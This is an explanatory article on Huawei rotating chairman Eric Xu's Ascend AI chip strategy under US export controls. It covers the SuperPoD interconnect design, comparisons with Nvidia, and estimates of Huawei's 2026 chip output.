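# Eric Xu of Huawei on Ascend chips, export controls and China's AI compute

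## Eric Xu and the origins of Huawei's AI chips

Eric Xu (Xu Zhijun) is a deputy chairman of Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, smartphones and chips, and one of three executives who take turns leading its board. He announced the company's AI strategy in 2018 and a year later launched its first data-centre AI chip, part of the Ascend family, Huawei's alternative to the American company Nvidia's processors. Xu argues that China can meet its demand for AI computing with the chipmaking processes it already has, by connecting large numbers of weaker chips into one machine. If he is right, US export controls on advanced chips will hold back Chinese AI less than policymakers hoped.

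Xu joined Huawei in 1993. According to Huawei's *Notice on Rotating Chair Tenure*, he has since run the wireless network business, served as chief strategy and marketing officer and then as chief products and solutions officer, and chaired the investment review board. He was one of the company's rotating chief executives before becoming a rotating chairman. His background in networks is relevant to his later work. In his keynote speech *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Xu (2025) credited Huawei's three decades in connectivity with solving the problem of linking thousands of AI chips.

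Each rotating chairman serves for six months, during which he or she is the company's "top leader" and heads the board and its executive committee, according to Huawei's *Notice on Rotating Chairman Tenure*. Liang Hua holds the separate post of chairman, although English-language reports often call Xu simply "chairman". In April 2026 Wang Tao (David Wang) replaced Hu Houkun (Ken Hu) as a vice chairman and took the turn that ended in September, according to Caixin's *Huawei Names Wang Tao Vice Chairman in Leadership Reshuffle* (2026). Xu and Wang share the rotation with Meng Wanzhou. Xu's current turn runs from 1 October 2026 to 31 March 2027, according to *徐直军10月1日起当值华为轮值董事长* (2026), a notice in the Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻.

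### What an AI chip consists of

An AI chip such as an Ascend is several pieces of silicon in one package. The logic die does the arithmetic. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it hold the numbers that make up an AI model and supply them to the logic die. Packaging mounts these pieces on a common base and connects them with short, dense wiring. A fast logic die with slow memory sits idle much of the time, so a company needs HBM as well as good logic dies to make a competitive AI chip. The research group Epoch AI regards HBM as the key bottleneck in Huawei's production.

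Logic dies are made in factories called foundries. A foundry's process node is its generation of manufacturing technology, and is named in nanometres (nm), such as 14nm or 7nm. A smaller number means more densely packed transistors, so a 7nm die can do more arithmetic than a 14nm die of the same size and uses less energy per operation.

Yield is the share of manufactured chips that work, and it depends heavily on die size. In the simplest textbook model, a process that leaves D random defects per square centimetre gives a yield of about e^(−AD) for dies of A square centimetres. At an illustrative 0.2 defects per square centimetre, 82% of phone chips of one square centimetre would work, but only 30% of AI chips of six square centimetres. When factory space is short, poor yields force a choice between products. In early 2024 Huawei was using one facility for both its phone processors and its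 AI chips, and demand for Ascend made it slow phone production, according to a Reuters report relayed by Fortune (2024).

Chip companies state speed in floating-point operations per second. One PFLOPS is a thousand trillion operations per second, or 1,000 TFLOPS. The figure means little without the number format. FP16 stores each number in 16 bits, which allows 65,536 bit patterns, while FP8 uses 8 bits, which allows 256. Many AI calculations still work at the lower precision, and shorter numbers need less circuitry and less memory traffic. Halving the length typically doubles the speed, so a chip with 1 PFLOPS in FP8 may be no faster than one with half a PFLOPS in FP16.

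### The 2018 strategy and the Ascend 910

Xu set out Huawei's AI strategy on 10 October 2018 at Huawei Connect, the company's annual conference in Shanghai. Huawei (2018) listed five parts: basic research, a "full-stack" set of products, an open ecosystem with trained people, AI features in existing products, and AI in Huawei's own operations. The full-stack products mattered most for what followed. "Full stack" meant that Huawei would supply every layer itself, including the Ascend chips, the CANN software for programming them, the MindSpore framework for building and training models, and ready-made services on top.

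The first two chips were the Ascend 310, for small devices such as phones and watches, and the Ascend 910, for data centres, as Futuriom's *Huawei Launches Ascend Chip, AI Strategy* (2018) reported. Forrester's *Key Takeaways From Huawei Connect 2018* described the 910 as a 7nm chip, which put it at the leading edge of manufacturing at the time. Xu was already promising "abundant and affordable computing power", but in 2018 he saw price as the obstacle, and Huawei's account of the strategy contains nothing about losing access to factories.

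The Ascend 910 went on sale on 23 August 2019, together with MindSpore. Huawei (2019) gave its speed as 256 TFLOPS in FP16 and 512 trillion operations a second on 8-bit integers. Its maximum power was 310 watts, below the 350 watts that the company had planned. Xu said the chip had "more computing power than any other AI processor in the world". Huawei also said that the 910 with MindSpore trained ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition model, about twice as fast as "other mainstream training cards" running Google's TensorFlow framework. It did not identify those cards, and all these figures come from its own tests. They do show that Huawei thought it was level with or ahead of Nvidia on single-chip performance, a claim that Xu no longer makes.

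MindSpore was the more unusual decision, since most developers already used American frameworks. Huawei said that a typical language model needed 20% fewer lines of core code in MindSpore than in the leading alternatives, and Xu promised to release the framework as open source in early 2020. He gave a different reason for it years later, in an interview reported in *Huawei’s Ultimate Weapon is not AI Chips, Says Huawei’s Rotating Chair* (Sun, 2025). He said that many experts had opposed MindSpore, but that a company that built on CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, might one day lose access to it. Sanctions had by then made that argument much stronger than it could have been in 2018.

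### How US measures reached Huawei

On 16 May 2019, three months before the launch, the US Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List, which bars organisations from receiving controlled American technology without a licence. According to Tomás (2021), in *Huawei expects U.S restrictions to remain in place for a long time*, the US government believed that the Chinese government used Huawei's equipment for spying. Barrett (2019) reported in *Huawei Launches New A.I. Chip As Company Enters ‘Battle Mode’ To Survive* that Flex, a contract manufacturer, soon cut production for Huawei, and that Google announced it would withdraw some Android services. The department softened the ban with two 90-day reprieves, but on the day of the second, in the week of the Ascend launch, it also added 46 Huawei subsidiaries to the list.

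For the AI chips, the listing first affected design. HiSilicon, Huawei's chip-design arm, used software from two American companies, Synopsys and Cadence. Xu confirmed at the launch that neither could now work with Huawei, and said that "there will always be alternative companies". Manufacturing was not yet affected. HiSilicon has no factories, and the Taiwanese foundry TSMC continued to make its chips. Xu told reporters that Huawei had got used to being on the list and did not expect to come off it. He said that efficiency would suffer, but that this was "not an insurmountable challenge". Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, sounded less calm in a memo to staff that week, calling the situation a "live or die moment".

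By the annual-report briefing of 31 March 2020, Xu sounded more like Ren. In Huawei's (2020) transcript, he said that suppliers had dropped out "all of a sudden" and that the company had spent heavily on research to patch the holes. Profit growth had slowed, he said, because "we had to survive first". He said Huawei had lost at least ten billion dollars in consumer revenue outside China.

At the same briefing, a journalist asked about reports that Washington might stop TSMC from supplying Huawei. It would do so under the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends US export law to goods that foreign companies make with American technology. Since nearly every advanced foundry uses American machines, the rule can apply to factories in Taiwan. Xu answered that Beijing would not watch Huawei "be slaughtered on the chopping board" and might ban American 5G chips in return. He also said Huawei could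 fall back on buying chips from Samsung in South Korea, MediaTek in Taiwan or Spreadtrum in mainland China.

The fallback failed in August 2020, when the US government barred chipmakers that rely on American technology from selling to Huawei, as Fortune (2020) reported. This closed off other suppliers along with TSMC. Huawei could still get licensed supplies of older chips from companies such as Qualcomm, but it could no longer have its own advanced designs made. It relied on its stockpile, and analysts at Counterpoint Research expected the phone chips to run out by March or April 2021. The Ascend 910 was also too scarce to sell to the internet companies that would have used it most. Xu recalled in the interview with Sun that Huawei "didn't dare" sell it to them and kept it for key national industries and public services.

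### From survival to supply

At Huawei's analyst summit in April 2021, Xu still told journalists that the goal for the year was "to survive". Tomás reported him as saying that the company had to plan for a long stay on the Entity List and could not build a strategy on "unrealistic hopes". He hoped that some manufacturer would find a way to serve China's chip market, worth about $400 billion a year, while complying with US rules, and that Huawei's inventory would last until then. LightCounting's *Huawei Analyst Summit 2021* (2021) judged that the sanctions had pushed Huawei "to the brink" by the end of 2020 and noted that managers had shared few details of a new plan.

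In his summit keynote, *Moving Forward Through Times of Uncertainty*, Xu (2021) did outline one. Huawei would improve its software to "reduce our demand for and reliance on chips", and invest more in businesses that do not need advanced processes, such as optical components and car parts. "Supply continuity" was the last of five initiatives, and here he described the problem rather than a solution. Citing the US Semiconductor Industry Association, he said regional self-sufficiency in semiconductors would cost at least $1 trillion up front and raise chip prices by 35% to 65%, so governments ought to restore trust in the global supply chain. He blamed that year's worldwide chip shortage directly on US action against Huawei. This was too simple, because although panic buying by Chinese companies probably contributed, the pandemic had also sharply raised demand for electronics.

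Xu's 2021 plan was for Huawei to need fewer chips, but his present approach to AI depends on using many more.

The next round of US controls, in October 2022, applied to China as a whole. It restricted sales of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, out of concern that the Chinese military would benefit. In his New Year message dated 30 December, *Forging Ahead and Rising Above Challenges to Ensure Sustainable Survival*, Xu nonetheless wrote that US restrictions had become "our new normal" and that Huawei was out of "crisis mode". He expected revenue of 636.9 billion yuan for 2022, 29% below the figure for 2020. (Revenue in 2025, at 880.9 billion yuan by Caixin's account, was still just short of the 2020 level.) Xu called for heavy research spending and for better quality from the suppliers that Huawei had brought into its rebuilt supply chain, but did not mention Ascend.

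Two months later, in a speech on 28 February 2023, Xu said that Huawei and domestic partners had "basically" completed a set of Chinese tools for designing chips at 14nm and would verify them during the year. The tools were a direct response to the loss of Synopsys and Cadence as suppliers. Huawei confirmed the speech to Bloomberg, whose *Huawei Touts Progress Replacing Chip Design Software Led by US* reported that the company had replaced 78 foreign tools in three years. Xu added that formidable challenges remained (Ma 2023, *Huawei's chip software heralds breakthrough*).

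The caution was justified. Bloomberg placed 14nm about four generations behind the best chips on sale, and according to Forrester, Huawei's Ascend 910 was already a 7nm design in 2018. The new tools could not yet design a chip as advanced as one Huawei had announced before it lost the old ones. Huawei also still needed a foundry to make its chips. Chinese foundries such as SMIC used American equipment too, so they needed a US licence to supply Huawei.

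At a press conference at the end of March 2023, Xu said that China's semiconductor industry would "get reborn under such sanctions" and that Huawei would support every effort at self-reliance, according to PhoneArena's *Huawei's chairman says U.S. sanctions will lead to the rebirth*. Japan announced its own restrictions on exports of chipmaking equipment the same day, China Daily reported. Yet by the end of the year Huawei was selling the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a processor that HiSilicon had designed and SMIC had made, according to the Washington think tank CSIS. In 2026 Xu treated his prediction as fulfilled, crediting the US restrictions with enabling China's chip supply chain to grow, as TechRadar's *Huawei's chairman officially thanks the US government* recounts.

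AI computing became prominent in his speeches later than this history might suggest. At the analyst summit in April 2024, he traced Huawei's "All Intelligence" strategy back to 2018 and promoted AI models that customers could use through an Ascend cloud service, but Huawei's summary (2024) does not mention limits on chips. He told the same audience that the company's most critical task that year was to attract apps to HarmonyOS, its operating system for phones, according to Yicai's *HarmonyOS App Ecosystem Is Huawei’s Key Focus for 2024, Rotating Chairman Says* (2024).

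In his September 2024 Huawei Connect keynote, translated in Geopolitechs' *Huawei Rotating Chairman Xu Zhijun*, Xu now said openly that mainland China would lag in process nodes for "a relatively long time". He said a lasting supply of computing power had to come from the nodes China could actually use, through a new architecture for the whole computer. That December the US government extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and more kinds of chipmaking equipment, which left the memory as exposed to the controls as the logic die beside it. Xu responded in his 2025 keynote by announcing that the next Ascend chips would use Huawei's own HBM.

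## Xu's plan to build large AI systems from weaker chips

Xu's remarks on process nodes in 2024 were part of a five-point argument, which he repeated at the start of his 2025 keynote:

1. AI can keep advancing only with a sustainable supply of computing power.
2. Mainland China will lag in process nodes for a relatively long time.
3. A sustainable supply therefore has to come from the nodes that China can actually get.
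4. AI has become the main source of demand for computing power, and this is changing how engineers design computers.
5. Huawei will therefore create a new computing architecture and use it to build SuperPoDs and SuperClusters.

A SuperPoD is a group of hundreds or thousands of NPUs (neural processing units, Huawei's term for AI chips) connected by links fast enough to let them work as one computer. A SuperCluster joins many SuperPoDs into a larger system.

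By 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had found ways to train strong models with much less computing power, which was an obvious objection to the first point. Xu accepted this, but replied that artificial general intelligence and "physical AI" would still need massive computing power.

China could in principle buy better chips abroad, so Xu also needs a reason to rely on domestic nodes. He gave one in September 2026 at a press roundtable with Liao Heng, chief scientist of HiSilicon, according to 母 (2026) in *华为开创AI时代计算架构*. He said that a country of 1.4 billion people whose whole economy runs on chips cannot depend on a seller who may agree one day and refuse the next, so full self-sufficiency is unavoidable, even if the chips are somewhat worse and less advanced. This argument concerns security of supply, and it would hold even if Huawei's machines never matched Nvidia's. The claim that system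 design can make up for older nodes is more ambitious and needs separate evidence.

The useful output of an AI system is roughly N × P × U, where N is the number of chips, P is the peak speed of each, and U is the share of that peak that the workload uses. The process node limits P. System design can contribute better links between chips, which raise U and let N grow without leaving chips idle while they wait for one another, but Huawei still has to manufacture all N chips.

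### The chip roadmap

In the 2025 keynote, Xu promised a new generation of Ascend chips every year, each with twice the computing power of the last. The table lists his dates and speeds, along with memory figures from Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*.

| Chip | Date planned in 2025 | FP8 speed | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Q1 2026 | 1 PFLOPS | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s |
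| Ascend 950DT | Q4 2026 | 1 PFLOPS | 144 GB | 4 TB/s |
| Ascend 960 | Q4 2027 | 2 PFLOPS | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 970 | Q4 2028 | 4 PFLOPS | 288 GB | 14.4 TB/s |

The two 950 chips use the same logic die with different memory because a trained model answers a request in two stages with different hardware needs. The first stage, prefill, processes the whole prompt. The chip loads each of the model's weights once and applies it to thousands of tokens (word fragments), so arithmetic speed is the main limit. The second stage, decode, generates the answer one token at a time. The chip has to load the weights again for each token, so the main limit is how fast it can read them from memory.

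To run at full FP8 speed, the 950PR must perform 625 operations for every byte it loads, and the 950DT must perform 250. Each one-byte weight is used in two operations per token, so the 950PR needs to process about 310 tokens together and the 950DT 125. A long prompt supplies that many at once, but decoding normally supplies only one per user at a time. Xu therefore assigned the 950PR to prefill and recommendation systems, and the 950DT to decode and training.

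Xu presented the split as a way to save customers money. Epoch AI suspects that a shortage of HBM was also a reason, and that the 950PR uses something closer to LPDDR, the cheaper and slower memory common in phones. The 950PR has only half the memory bandwidth of the older Ascend 910C, which supports this view.

In September 2026 David Wang, then rotating chair, moved up the schedule for the next generation of Ascend chips. According to *华为全联接大会* (董, 2026), the 960DT moved to the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned, and the 960PR to the third quarter, one quarter earlier. The 970 stayed in 2028, and Wang added a 980 for 2029. Xu told reporters that only the pace had changed and that the 960's specifications were the same.

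The schedule for the large machines has not moved up as much. Wang set the air-cooled 960 SuperPoD for the third quarter of 2027 and the liquid-cooled version for the fourth, the quarter Xu had given in 2025 for the Atlas 960.

### What Huawei had delivered by December 2026

Huawei's most widely deployed SuperPoD is still the Atlas 900 A3, which links up to 384 Ascend 910C chips. In September 2025, Xu said more than 300 of these systems had been deployed. A year later the total had passed 1,000, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). Some reports, including 董's, apply that figure to the newer 950 systems, but Xu gave it for the 910C at the roundtable.

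The 950 generation was only starting to reach customers. Wang said in September that 950 SuperPoDs had entered commercial use. Xu was more cautious at the roundtable, saying that sales of the 950PR were not yet large, SuperPoDs with the 950DT were still in testing, and volume supply would begin at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Both could be right if the first commercial systems mostly used the 950PR. Huawei's cloud division planned to open a service on 950 clusters on 30 September in China and on 30 November abroad, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026). The first cluster of 950DT chips began operating in mid-November, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026), which cited the South China Morning Post. It cost 1 billion yuan (about $150 million)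 and serves foreign customers. The 950DT therefore arrived roughly on time, though probably in small numbers.

Huawei has kept to its planned dates more closely than to its planned system sizes. The next table compares the 2025 plans with the 2026 systems. The figures for the Atlas 950 that Huawei showed in July come from 腾讯科技's *华为“韬定律”新进展* (2026), and those for the Atlas 960E come from a Huawei press release (2026).

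| System | Plan in 2025 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas 950 SuperPoD | 8,192 chips, 8 EFLOPS in FP8 | 1,024 chips, 1 EFLOPS in FP8 |
| Atlas 960 SuperPoD | 15,488 chips, 30 EFLOPS in FP8 | Atlas 960E: 4,096 chips, 8 EFLOPS in FP8 |
| Atlas 950 SuperCluster | More than 520,000 chips, 524 EFLOPS in FP8 | About 256,000 chips, in deployment and testing |

The 1,024-chip machine is probably a building block of the full one. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's design puts 64 chips in a rack and 16 racks in a pod of 1,024, then joins eight pods through another layer of switches. The July machine did not need that last layer, which is the hardest part. The state news agency Xinhua now treats 1,024 as the generation's limit, reporting in *华为发布新一代AI算力基础设施* (董 and 白, 2026) that the maximum had risen from 1,024 cards to 4,096 with the 960.

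Huawei does not seem to have dropped the larger Atlas 960. In *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, Shilov (2026) still cited clusters of 15,488 chips, now with up to 120 EFLOPS. But the version Huawei has launched for 2027 will have only the FP8 speed Xu had promised for the Atlas 950 in 2026.

At the roundtable, Liao gave two reasons for building a cluster of about 256,000 chips: it has roughly the memory needed to train models of 10 to 40 trillion parameters, and a single site can draw enough power for it from the Chinese grid. Huawei still advertises clusters of up to a million chips for the 960 generation, according to *华为在2026全联接大会发布昇腾960超节点，采用NPO技术* (杨, 2026). A cluster that size would need about 245 SuperPoDs of 4,096 chips each, compared with 65 of the planned 15,488-chip SuperPoDs. With smaller SuperPoDs, more of the traffic has to cross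 the slower links between them.

### How UnifiedBus links the chips

Chips that train one model together must constantly exchange results, and the full Atlas 950 would place them in 160 cabinets spread across 1,000 square metres. Copper cables carry data fast enough, but Xu says they can connect at most two cabinets. Optical cables reach much further, but their modules fail more often, and large systems need many of them. If each module failed once in 50 years on average, a machine with 48,000 of them would lose one about every nine hours. A single broken link can interrupt a training run.

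Huawei's answer is UnifiedBus, a protocol and a set of components for linking processors, memory and storage. It detects a fault on an optical path within about 100 nanoseconds and switches to another path without affecting the software running on the machine. Huawei also redesigned the optical modules. Xu said in 2025 that these changes had made optical links 100 times more reliable and extended their range beyond 200 metres. Existing technology also offered only about a fifth of the bandwidth that a SuperPoD needs between cabinets, so Huawei combined several ports on each chip. Xu put the resulting delay between cabinets at 2.1 microseconds, compared with about 3 for the best existing systems.

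The 960 generation goes further by using near-packaged optics, which turn electrical signals into light about five centimetres from the chip. In the Atlas 960E, 5,500 of these units, called Hi-ONE, replace 48,000 ordinary modules. Their total capacity is about the same (39.6 petabits a second compared with 38.4), but far fewer parts can fail, and Huawei says the change saves more than 550 kilowatts. Some competitors favour co-packaged optics, which convert the signals within about five millimetres of the chip. Xu told reporters that Huawei's method costs nearly 40% less and that owners don't have to scrap the processor when an optical unit fails.

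The single protocol saves time when data enters or leaves a rack. Nvidia uses NVLink inside a rack and usually InfiniBand between racks, and Liao said that passing data from one to the other takes microseconds. He said the step takes about 150 nanoseconds with UnifiedBus on both sides. A processor can also read from and write to distant memory directly, without sending a message and waiting for software at the other end to reply.

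Liao (2026), in *Many Processors, Still One Computer*, claims that this cuts a round trip from tens of microseconds to around 100 nanoseconds, a factor of roughly 500. The comparison favours Huawei because its baseline is TCP/IP, the ordinary internet protocol, while large AI clusters already use a faster method called RDMA. The 100-nanosecond figure can apply only over short distances. Light takes about five nanoseconds to travel a metre of fibre, so even with no delay in the switches, a signal could go at most ten metres and back in that time.

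### What Peerium adds

Peerium is Huawei's name, new in September 2026, for the architecture of these machines. Liao's paper gives the theory, although it does not use the name. He starts from bulk synchronous parallel (BSP) computing, a model that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant published in 1990. A BSP program runs in "supersteps". Every processor works on its own data, the processors exchange results, and all of them wait at a barrier until the exchange is complete. The time for a superstep is

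T = w + V/B + L

where w is the working time of the slowest processor, V the volume of data exchanged, B the network's throughput and L the time for the barrier.

In a machine that fills a data hall, neighbouring chips communicate much faster than distant ones, so no single value of B or L describes the whole machine. Liao's "Nested BSP" treats each layer, from the chip package through the rack to the data hall, as a BSP machine with its own B and L. Work that requires chips to communicate constantly stays on the inner layers.

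AI training suits this arrangement. Tensor parallelism splits a single matrix multiplication among several chips, which must synchronise many times in each layer of the model, so engineers keep it among neighbouring chips. Data parallelism, in which groups of chips train copies of the model on different data, combines results only once per training step and can span several halls. Larger blocks of work also help, because doubling the edge of a matrix tile multiplies the arithmetic by eight but the data moved by only four.

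Liao acknowledges that engineers already arrange training this way by hand. Peerium adds a programming model that represents the layers explicitly, and a rule that the units in each layer are peers. In a conventional server, a host processor directs the AI chips and becomes a bottleneck as the system grows. On UnifiedBus, any processor, memory unit or storage drive can start a transfer.

Liao also concedes that bandwidth falls with distance, and that some workloads do not divide into smaller copies of themselves. He advises keeping those workloads inside one SuperPoD, so a 1,024-chip machine is a poor substitute for an 8,192-chip one when running them.

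### Xu's comparison with Nvidia

In the 2025 keynote, Xu compared the full Atlas 950 with Nvidia's NVL144, a system due in the second half of 2026. The Atlas would have 56.8 times as many chips and 6.7 times the computing power. By these figures, each Nvidia GPU would have about 8.5 times the computing power of an Ascend 950DT.

Even this understates the gap, because the "144" is the number of dies, and Nvidia puts two in each package, which is why it has since renamed the system NVL72. The Ascend 950 also has two logic dies per package, so Nvidia is ahead by a factor of about 17 whether the comparison is between packages or dies.

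The Nvidia system also fits in one rack, while the Atlas needs 160 cabinets. By Xu's own ratio, the 1,024-chip machine that Huawei showed in July has only about 84% of that rack's computing power. Customers who want more can buy more Nvidia racks, and Google already links 9,216 of its own AI chips in one pod, according to Epoch AI. The case for Huawei's SuperPoD design therefore depends on how well its chips work together, not on size alone.

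### Does a SuperPoD work as one computer?

Epoch AI doubts that the full Atlas 950 will behave like a single machine. In an Nvidia rack, all 72 GPUs can send data at full speed at once, to any other GPU in the rack. Huawei cannot provide this for 8,192 chips. Its advertised 2 TB/s per chip is the rate at which a chip can exchange data with the shared network, and congestion may slow traffic to a distant chip. Huawei does not publish the system's bandwidth between pairs of chips or its bisection bandwidth (the rate at which one half of the machine can send data to the other), and outsiders would need both to judge the system.

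The missing figures matter for large "mixture-of-experts" models, which send each token to a few specialised parts of the network. Spreading those parts over many chips is one of the most promising uses of a SuperPoD. Liao's paper describes the resulting traffic as sensitive to bisection bandwidth. Epoch AI is more optimistic about this, because the messages are so small that the number each chip can send per second matters more than the bandwidth of the links.

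Xu responds that Nvidia's advantage holds only within a rack. He told reporters that bandwidth in the NVL72 falls from 1.8 TB/s inside the rack to 0.2 TB/s outside it, while Huawei's UnifiedBus provides up to 0.8 TB/s between cabinets. Epoch AI gives 0.9 and 0.1 TB/s for the same Nvidia system because it counts traffic in one direction, while Xu counts both. Both sets of figures show a ninefold drop. If Xu's figure for UnifiedBus also counts both directions, Huawei's links between cabinets are up to four times as fast as Nvidia's.

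Xu has a good case for the 384-chip 910C system, which Huawei has already sold in quantity. Epoch AI accepts that all its chips can communicate at full speed across 16 racks. There is much less evidence that systems of thousands of chips can do the same. Xu said that everyone would like data to travel equally fast within a rack, between racks and between data centres, but Liao's paper treats the loss of speed with distance as a matter of physics. Nvidia is moving somewhat in Xu's direction. Epoch AI expects it to have a 576-GPU system with optical links between racks in 2028.

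Xu said tests had verified that UnifiedBus greatly improves model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), the share of a system's peak speed that goes into useful calculations for the model. He said leading model companies liked this most about training on the Ascend 950. *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！韬定律立功性能翻倍，剑指英伟达* (李, 2026) reports that Yang Chaobin, who heads Huawei's network and computing business, said MFU rose from 20% to 35% for clusters of 100,000 chips. These are Huawei's own figures, and they are hard to assess without knowing the model, the number format and the system that achieved 20%. Xu also said at the same roundtable that the 950DT SuperPoDs were still in testing.

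If Yang's figures are right, the same chips do 1.75 times as much useful work. That is a large gain, but much smaller than the 17-fold difference in peak speed. Even if Nvidia's systems ran at 20% of their peak speed and Huawei's at 35%, Huawei would need almost ten Ascend 950DT chips to match each Nvidia GPU.

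## How many chips Huawei can make and how well they work

Huawei could partly make up for needing almost ten chips to match one Nvidia GPU by making very large numbers of them, but Xu admits that it can't yet. At the September 2026 roundtable, he said that Huawei supplies every Ascend chip it can produce and that this is still far from enough for the Chinese market. The number of developers who train on Ascend will depend more on Huawei's output than on its marketing. Xu expects supply to catch up with demand worldwide around 2029, and probably later in China.

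Xu said China's bottlenecks were basically the same as everyone else's because the industry had not prepared for such a surge in AI. But one important difference is that Nvidia can buy HBM from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, while US controls keep those companies from selling it to Huawei.

### Ascend's share of the Chinese market

Xu also said that, on the data Huawei can count, Ascend should already have overtaken Nvidia in China, though he conceded that Nvidia's share is hard to measure. The claim is plausible, but Ascend's lead would reflect government restrictions as much as the quality of the chips. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire notes that Beijing refused imports of the H20, then the best Nvidia chip that Washington allowed China to buy.

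Since January 2026 a US rule has allowed licensed sales of the much faster H200. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the rule could permit exports of up to a million chips. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so a million of them would have more computing power than all the Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Huawei could therefore lead in units but trail in computing power. Anyone making an independent count would have to cover both, and decide how to treat smuggled Nvidia chips and those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

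### Epoch AI's estimate for 2026

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's output mainly from its memory supply. It works out how much memory of each kind Huawei can get, matches it to the chips that can use it, and divides by the amount each chip needs. For the 950PR, which probably does not use HBM, Epoch AI relies on a reported plan to ship 750,000 units.

It then converts the chips into H100-equivalents. A 950 counts as about half an H100, because it runs at 1 PFLOPS in FP8 and the H100 runs at 1.98. The older 910C does not support FP8, so Epoch AI compares FP16 speeds and counts each 910C as about 0.8 of an H100. The last column below applies these ratios to each line.

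| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |
| Total | 1.5 million | | 880,000 |

Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's production at 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei would therefore produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, and no more than 6% even at the extremes of the estimated ranges.

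A teardown of the 910C found logic dies from TSMC and HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix. The 910C makes up 29% of the units but 39% of the computing power, so Huawei depends more on foreign parts than the chip count suggests. According to Epoch AI, Huawei got around US controls in 2024 by buying about $500 million of TSMC wafers through another company, Sophgo. The research firm SemiAnalysis counted more than 2.9 million Ascend dies in this stockpile, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. In its September 2025 report *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, SemiAnalysis expected the dies to run out within nine months. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the stockpiled HBM in 2026.

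Several inputs are little better than informed guesses. Epoch AI assumes that Chinese companies stockpiled 13 million HBM stacks of 16 GB each before the controls of December 2024, and that Huawei received 80% of them, or 166 million GB. Chips made in late 2024 and 2025 used about 122 million GB, including packaging losses. That left enough for 280,000 910Cs. This estimate is very sensitive to the assumptions because the remainder is a fairly small difference between two large numbers. If Huawei had received 70% of the stacks, it would have enough left for only 150,000 910Cs.

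The smuggling figures are even weaker. Epoch AI infers them from unusually high revenue at two Samsung distributors, assumes a price of $15 per GB, and calls the result "highly speculative".

The estimate for Chinese HBM depends on how quickly CXMT, China's largest memory manufacturer, expands. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's forecast that CXMT will increase its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026, and assumes that Huawei gets 75% of the output. A smaller company, XMC, adds a tenth as much. Epoch AI also assumes that the 950DTs made in 2026 carry 96 GB of memory. With the 144 GB that Xu announced, the same supply would cover 160,000 chips instead of 240,000.

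More recent evidence is mixed. *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume yet, and that Huawei was shipping HBM without naming its source. But a person who spoke to Bloomberg in September expected Huawei to make hundreds of thousands of 950DTs this year. Since the first cluster of these chips began operating only in mid-November, Epoch AI's total of 320,000 is more likely to be too high than too low.

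The supply Epoch AI estimates for the whole of 2026 would not fill one full Atlas 950 SuperCluster. As Xu described it in 2025, the cluster has 64 SuperPoDs of 8,192 chips each, or 524,288 950DTs, which is about 1.6 times that supply. The cluster of about 256,000 chips that Huawei is now deploying would take 80% of the year's supply if it uses only 950DTs.

### How other estimates compare

Estimates for 2025 already differed by a factor of four. According to McGuire, the US Commerce Department expected China to make 200,000 AI chips that year, and people familiar with Huawei's plans said 300,000 to 400,000. The Decoder reports that SemiAnalysis projected 805,000, close to Epoch AI's 800,000, but McGuire says SemiAnalysis put the number of finished chips at only 200,000 to 300,000.

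Confusion between dies and finished chips may explain some of the spread in estimates. IEEE ComSoc Techblog's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* cites a 2025 Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026 and up to 1.6 million dies across the Ascend line. At two dies per chip, 1.6 million dies would make about 800,000 finished chips, little more than half of Epoch AI's estimate.

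In McGuire's median case, Huawei makes a million chips in 2026, which gives it about 2% of Nvidia's computing power. In his high case, it makes two million, which raises the share to about 4%. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* puts the share below 1%, but it compares only 750,000 of Huawei's newest chips with the output of all Huawei's US competitors.

Huawei has shipped 1,000 or more SuperPoDs to over 370 customers, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). If all of them were full 384-chip systems, they would contain roughly 400,000 910Cs. That total is consistent with Epoch AI's estimates, since Huawei also sells smaller servers, but it does not confirm them. Teardowns of the 950DT would be more informative, because they could show who makes its memory.

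### Smaller dies and the other limits on output

The 910C has two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and the 950 has two of about 400. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank them because it now depends on SMIC, whose process is less mature than TSMC's. To show the effect of size, Epoch assumes a 70% yield for a 137-square-millimetre phone chip, which implies about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. At that rate, the textbook formula gives a yield of 18% for the 910C's dies and 35% for the 950's. A wafer also fits more of the smaller dies, so it produces about 3.3 times as many good ones. Each 950 is slower than a 910C, but a wafer of 950 dies still provides about twice as much computing power. Real yields will differ, partly because chipmakers can sell some faulty dies with the damaged parts switched off.

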